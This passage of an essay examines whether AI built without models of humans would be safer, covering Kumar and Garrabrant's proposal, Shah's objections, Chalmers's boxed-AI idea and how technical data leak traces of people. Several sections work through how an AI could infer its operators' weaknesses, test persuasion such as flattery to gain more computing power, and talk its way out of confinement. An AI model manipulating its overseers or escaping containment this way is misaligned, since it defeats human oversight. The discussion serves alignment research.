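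The difference from the earlier experiments is partly scale, since 10,000 agents can try many more approaches than a small model with 128 attempts. The agents also started from a much better position, because nobody had made them unlearn a method or disguised the names of theorems, so they could draw on everything mathematicians had published. A computer could also check the proof, so wrong ideas only wasted time.

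Uzunoglu and colleagues give some reasons why background knowledge and checking should matter so much. They trained models to propose materials with particular properties and changes to DNA with particular effects, then counted how many proposals exactly matched results published after the models' training data ended. Models made more discoveries when a larger share of their training facts appeared only once. They also show that, under their assumptions, a model that produces new truths must also produce a proportional number of falsehoods. If half of the plausible but unseen statements in a field are true, the model will produce, on average, one falsehood for every discovery. A proof checker can reject false proofs, but someone proposing a new material has to make and test it.

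Physicists can sometimes make similar progress without new measurements. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* cites the charm quark, which theorists proposed so that certain unwanted effects would cancel in their equations, and which experimenters later found. The paper argues that automated systems can't reach such ideas without a formal theory in which to prove theorems, and that no known discovery system has one. Models that can prove major theorems may now be able to supply part of what is missing.

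This kind of reasoning works only for facts that follow from others. Uzunoglu and colleagues use Kalai and Vempala's distinction between systematic and arbitrary facts. Anyone who understands decimals can see that 2.3 is less than 8.7 without having seen the comparison before, but nobody can deduce that *The Shining* was published in 1977. The behaviour of the Navier–Stokes equations is systematic, so enough reasoning could in principle settle it without more data. The label on City 50337 was arbitrary, and GPT-3.5 could connect it with Paris only because the researchers had supplied thousands of distances and directions.

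## The case for and against building AI without models of humans

A strong reasoner might work out that people get tired, because other animals do, but it could never deduce the name of the person at the keyboard. How much an AI could work out about people matters for a proposal in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), where Kumar and Garrabrant asked researchers to put more effort into AI that works well without human models. They did not want to end research on AI that learns human preferences, but they thought hardly anyone was doing practical engineering on the alternative.

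### Why leave people out

Their main reason is that people have to check what an AI produces. Suppose an AI designs a transit system for a new city and the reviewers like the plans. If the AI has no idea what reviewers like, plans that look good probably are good, because it couldn't have aimed for their approval. An AI with a detailed model of its reviewers may instead have found a plan that impresses them but works badly. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies past tests instead of the subject, so a high score no longer shows that the student knows much about it.

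Leaving out models of humans doesn't remove the problem completely. Developers who reject a bad design will adjust the system and try again, and after enough rounds they may end up with a system that fools them. Kumar and Garrabrant think the pressure from these repeated adjustments is weaker than the pressure inside the system because it acts far less often.

A reader of the post gave a numerical argument for having safeguards that don't all rely on learning human values. Suppose three safeguards each have a 60 per cent chance of working in an accident, and one is enough. The chance that at least one works is about 94 per cent (1 − 0.4³) if they fail independently, but only 60 per cent if they always fail together.

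Ordinary bugs are another worry. Accidentally reversing the goal of a puzzle-solving AI makes it bad at puzzles, but if the goal refers to what people want, the AI pursues what they least want. OpenAI researchers accidentally reversed the goal when they trained a version of GPT-2 on human ratings. The model learned to write fluent, sexually explicit text, because the raters had instructions to score such text very low. The researchers were asleep during training and noticed only when it had finished.

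Kumar and Garrabrant also fear that others could coerce an AI that cares about people by threatening those people, and that a detailed enough simulation of a person might suffer. The most relevant risk here is manipulation, because an AI that understands psychology can predict which mistakes its overseers will make and how they will react to it.

They concede that even if an AI without human models could prove any theorem or build objects atom by atom, it isn't obvious how its owners would use that to create a better future. They also acknowledge that people who write down a goal explicitly tend to leave out things they care about, which an AI with a human model could fill in, and that for some jobs, imitating human thought may be the best method.

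Yudkowsky had described a similar idea on Arbital, a website about AI alignment. He called it a behaviorist genie. A "genie" is an AI that carries out orders, and "behaviorist" refers to the psychologists who refused to discuss what goes on inside the mind. The AI would understand materials and technology very well, but could model minds only in a few simple, approved ways. He hoped this limit would make it less able to manipulate its programmers and less likely to create simulated people, while leaving it capable of important work.

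The AI would need a reliable way to tell whenever it was modelling a human or anything that humans have partly affected, which on Earth covers most of what an AI might study. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, commented on the page that the idea might become relevant one day, but seemed too improbable to think about until more urgent problems ran out.

### Shah's objections

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued in reply to the 2019 post that an AI needs many bits of information about people to find the tiny fraction of possible actions that they want it to take. An AI with that much information would understand people well, so preventing it from understanding them would make it much less useful. He also argued that developers who built such limited AI would fall behind those who did not, unless the whole world coordinated or one developer had an enormous lead. Even a developer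 with that lead would have to decide how to use the lead with an AI that could not consider how society would react.

In February 2021 Shah, by then at DeepMind, discussed this with Garrabrant, and Rob Bensinger later published an edited transcript. Garrabrant's main reason for avoiding human models had changed. The 2019 post had put human modelling "very close" to manipulation. One reader found this hard to take seriously, because nobody would worry that a police statistician's simple model for predicting which crimes detectives will solve was close to planning the perfect crime. Garrabrant explained that he meant an overseer would struggle to tell the two apart. He thought that with 20 years of work, researchers might learn to tell an AI thinking about physics from one thinking about people, but he had no hope that they could tell an AI that models people honestly from one trying to manipulate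 them.

Shah was more optimistic about oversight and did not want to lose it. Overseers who comment on how an AI reasons, not just on its answers, can correct bad reasoning early. But Garrabrant pointed out that such comments carry a lot of information about the people who make them. Shah had not appreciated this before, and guessed that the comments might increase the information about humans in a physics AI tenfold (he said he had made the number up). For a sales AI, the increase might be 1 per cent, because the task already involves so much information about people.

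An AI that gets no such comments has to discover how to reason by itself, through something like evolution, and may end up reasoning in ways nobody understands. Garrabrant accepted this and argued only that the two dangers differ in kind, and that researchers should study both because he wasn't satisfied with any existing plan.

They also disagreed about what happens as systems become more capable. Shah agreed that a science AI somewhat smarter than people would probably be safer if it knew nothing about them, because it could not carry out a deception. He was much more frightened of a vastly smarter one. If it had goals, it might seek more resources, investigate the outside world, and learn about people very quickly. Garrabrant did not want to rely on such systems forever. He imagined using one to invent something specific, such as a way to scan brains, that would make the next step safer.

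Both thought the plan was unlikely to work, and Shah thought the usual approach was more than a hundred times more likely to succeed. He seems to have been right about competition, since the leading developers have kept training their models on human text. The agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem had also learned from such text, so their success isn't evidence that an AI could reach that level without it. Garrabrant's point about detection doesn't depend on which developers get ahead, and it still seems a good reason to want some systems that have no legitimate reason to think about people.

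### Would it lack what inference about people needs?

All of this assumes that an AI built without human models would stay ignorant of people. One argument for thinking so runs:

1. Feats of inference about people depend on anchors.
2. Anchors come from knowledge of people.
3. An AI built without human models has no knowledge of people.
4. So it could not perform such feats.

The first premise holds when the answer is a name, a sound or the meaning of a word, but not when it is a prediction of more data of the same kind. A program given a city's unlabelled phone records can predict which router a phone will be near tonight with no background knowledge that people exist.

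The second premise is too broad. The daylight method located webcams using only the sun and an accurate clock as anchors. Physical anchors can lead a solver to places, times and materials, but not to people's arbitrary choices, such as which sign to use for *ti* or what to call a town.

The third premise describes the AI when its training ends, but the conclusion needs it to remain true afterwards. This is a demanding requirement, because a solver who has already worked out the structure needs very few anchors. Ventris deciphered most of a script after assuming three sounds and guessing the names of two towns. An AI that had already sorted its data into groups could likewise learn a great deal from one labelled example. The argument therefore works for arbitrary facts about people and for an AI that nobody ever tells anything.

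### Could it rebuild them from technical data?

The opposing argument is that nobody would have to tell it:

1. People produce the technical data that such an AI would learn from.
2. Whatever people produce carries traces of them.
3. A strong reasoner can combine many small traces.
4. So the AI could rebuild a model of people.

The first premise is true of almost any useful data. The main exceptions are data from worlds that a program generates and from games that an AI plays against itself. When a system learns Go this way, the only human input is the rules and the size of the board.

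The second premise is also true, but some traces reveal much more than others. The weakest is probably counting in tens. Engineers round to tenths and hundredths, though nothing in physics favors ten, so a reader might guess that the makers have ten of something. The numbers alone aren't enough to establish that the makers have fingers, because people have also counted in twelves, twenties and sixties, and programmers often use sixteen.

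Units reveal more about where the makers live. Chemists commonly list the properties of substances at 25 °C and about one atmosphere of pressure, conditions that are convenient for chemists. Engineering formulas often contain 9.80665, the standard acceleration of gravity in metres per second squared. A physicist who had never heard of Earth could conclude that the makers live on a rocky planet with liquid water and a fairly thick atmosphere, and could say how fast things fall there.

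File formats contain clues about their makers' senses. A compact disc stores 44,100 sound samples a second, and a recording can capture pitches only up to half its sampling rate. This suggests that listeners probably can't hear pitches much above 22,000 cycles a second, and the true limit for people is about 20,000. Screens produce colours by mixing red, green and blue light, which suggests eyes with three kinds of colour sensor. JPEG, the photograph format that the solver of the bismuth file recognised, usually stores colour in less detail than brightness, which suggests that viewers are bad at seeing fine detail in colour. A developer who removed every word from a collection of pictures would still leave this information about human vision in the format.

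Instrument logs show when people work. Suppose a laboratory's log has 1,000 entries made by hand. If the day of the week made no difference, about 286 would fall on any chosen pair of days, give or take 14. If only 50 fall on Saturdays and Sundays, chance can't explain the shortfall. The planet's rotation could produce a daily rhythm, but nothing in astronomy repeats exactly every seven days. An AI could conclude that whoever made the entries follows a shared, invented calendar. It might also notice that readings taken from a dial end in 0 or 5 too often, because people round.

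Computer code is far richer, because programmers write comments in ordinary language beside instructions that a machine can run. An AI that understands the instructions already knows what many of the comments are about. The word "sort" may appear next to a line that puts a list in order, and "biggest" next to a line that finds the largest item. Each pair is an anchor, like the pictures of tripods beside the words on the Pylos tablet, and public code contains an enormous number of them. Variable names such as `price` and `birthday` add words from everyday life. Developers can use a filter to delete comments and replace the names with random letters, but this filtering, too, would be imperfect.

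An AI trained on biology and medicine would need hardly any inference to learn about humans, because these fields describe them directly. An anatomy textbook gives the number of fingers. Psychiatric research describes fear, grief and addiction, and reports of drug trials explain why patients must not know who received the real drug. Developers could leave medicine out of the training data, as Rathi and Radford did, but many people would want a scientific AI mainly to cure diseases.

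The third premise needs some care because traces can overlap, as the snow poles and road markings do in the Norwegian photograph. Ten thousand tables of decimals reveal little more about their makers than ten do. Still, the AI doesn't need a goal of learning about people to combine the traces. If its training rewards accurate prediction, it will predict a laboratory's log better once it has learned about weekends. It may learn them as just another regularity in the instrument, without any concept of a person who goes home on Friday.

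### From ten fingers to one operator

Whether the conclusion follows depends on what counts as a model of people. An AI could know a lot about the makers' bodies without being able to predict what any of them will do next. Almost everyone has ten fingers, so this fact provides virtually none of the 33 bits needed to identify one person on Earth. It is also almost useless for inferring what the makers' minds are like, since a creature with ten fingers could be solitary, fearless or incapable of lying.

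The knowledge that matters most for safety is about what people generally do, and technical data contain some of it. Programs that reject the password "123456" presumably do so because people chose it. Software shows an "Are you sure?" prompt before it deletes a file, and pilots use checklists for tasks they have done many times. An AI could infer from these precautions that people forget things, act in haste and take the easy option, which is nearly all Herivel needed to know to think of the lazy Enigma operator.

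Persuasion is harder. An AI that wants its operator to approve a request for more computing power has to know how the answer depends on the wording, for example whether flattery helps or makes the operator suspicious. If chemical measurements would look the same either way, they multiply the odds by exactly one in Turing's formula, so the AI can't learn the answer from them, however long it thinks or however many such measurements it has.

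An AI without a model of humans that knew evolutionary biology might still reasonably guess that members of a social species care what others think of them, and would then consider flattery early on. This suggests that removing biology would do more to keep an AI ignorant of people than disguising the units or the decimal numbers. But a guess about social animals in general is a poor guide to how one operator will behave at a given time.

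### Contact, feedback and new text

An AI can narrow down its guesses much more easily if it can test them on someone. Suppose it has 1,024 equally plausible theories of how its operator makes decisions. Ten well-chosen yes-or-no questions could be enough to find the right one. If one answer in ten is misleading, each answer provides only about half a bit of information, and the AI needs around 19 questions.

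The philosopher David Chalmers saw this danger. According to *The leakproof singularity* (2009), a blogger's account of one of his talks, Chalmers proposed that people create AI inside simulated worlds, give it no outside input and go slowly. Observers could watch everything, but the AI must not be able to detect their reactions, because it could use them to learn how to talk its way out. Chalmers recognised that nobody could achieve this perfectly. People design the simulated world, so it contains hints about them, and an AI that had no effect on anyone outside would be useless.

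Ordinary development also breaks the rule against reactions, though less obviously. When developers test a system, reject it and train a new version, their judgement affects the new version even though no version ever interacts with them. Each decision to accept or reject carries at most one bit of information, so a thousand rounds carry at most a thousand bits. That is tiny compared with a training set, but all of it is about what the developers approve of.

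An AI could also learn more about people from a short conversation than from a much larger archive of telescope readings. By Shannon's estimate of about one bit per letter, 500 words of English contain roughly 2,500 bits, while a terabyte of readings contains up to eight trillion. But nearly all the bits in the readings are about stars, while those in the conversation are about a language, a person and what that person finds worth mentioning. If the AI also had suitable records to search, 33 bits from the conversation could be enough to identify the speaker.

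In a conversation, the AI can also ask about whatever it is least sure of, whereas an archive covers only what interested its authors and may be repetitive. It can ask directly for arbitrary facts, such as the operator's name or who signs the budget. It also knows exactly what it said before each reply, so it can match the reply against that, much as a codebreaker matches a crib with ciphertext.

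None of this requires a shared language at the start. Linguists have learned languages from speakers they shared no words with, by holding up one stick, then two, and writing down what the speaker said. A living Minoan who named a few objects would probably help decipher Linear A more than another thousand inscriptions would. For an AI, anyone who labels a picture or corrects a wrong answer could be the operator who points at things.

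An AI can learn only so much about people from one conversation. The operator may be joking, lying or unlike other people, and an AI that generalised from a single engineer might get everybody else badly wrong. New text would correct this, because it covers far more people and situations. An AI that can already read English could use it at once, as O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did with biology abstracts. If the AI gets access to the internet, most of the benefit of keeping human text out of its training is lost.

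Developers can avoid some of these leaks by using a program to check the AI's work. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest that existing safety methods might work without human modelling if an independent algorithm replaced the human feedback. This is already practical in mathematics, where a proof checker shows only whether a proof is valid, which doesn't depend on who wrote the checker. Nobody has an equivalent for a transit system. The method also gives up the oversight that Shah wanted to keep, because a checker doesn't assess how the AI reached its answer. Overseers could read the AI's reasoning without ever responding to it, but if they saw something alarming, they could only ignore it or switch the system off. If they then trained a replacement to avoid the same fault, the new system would contain a little information about what alarms them.
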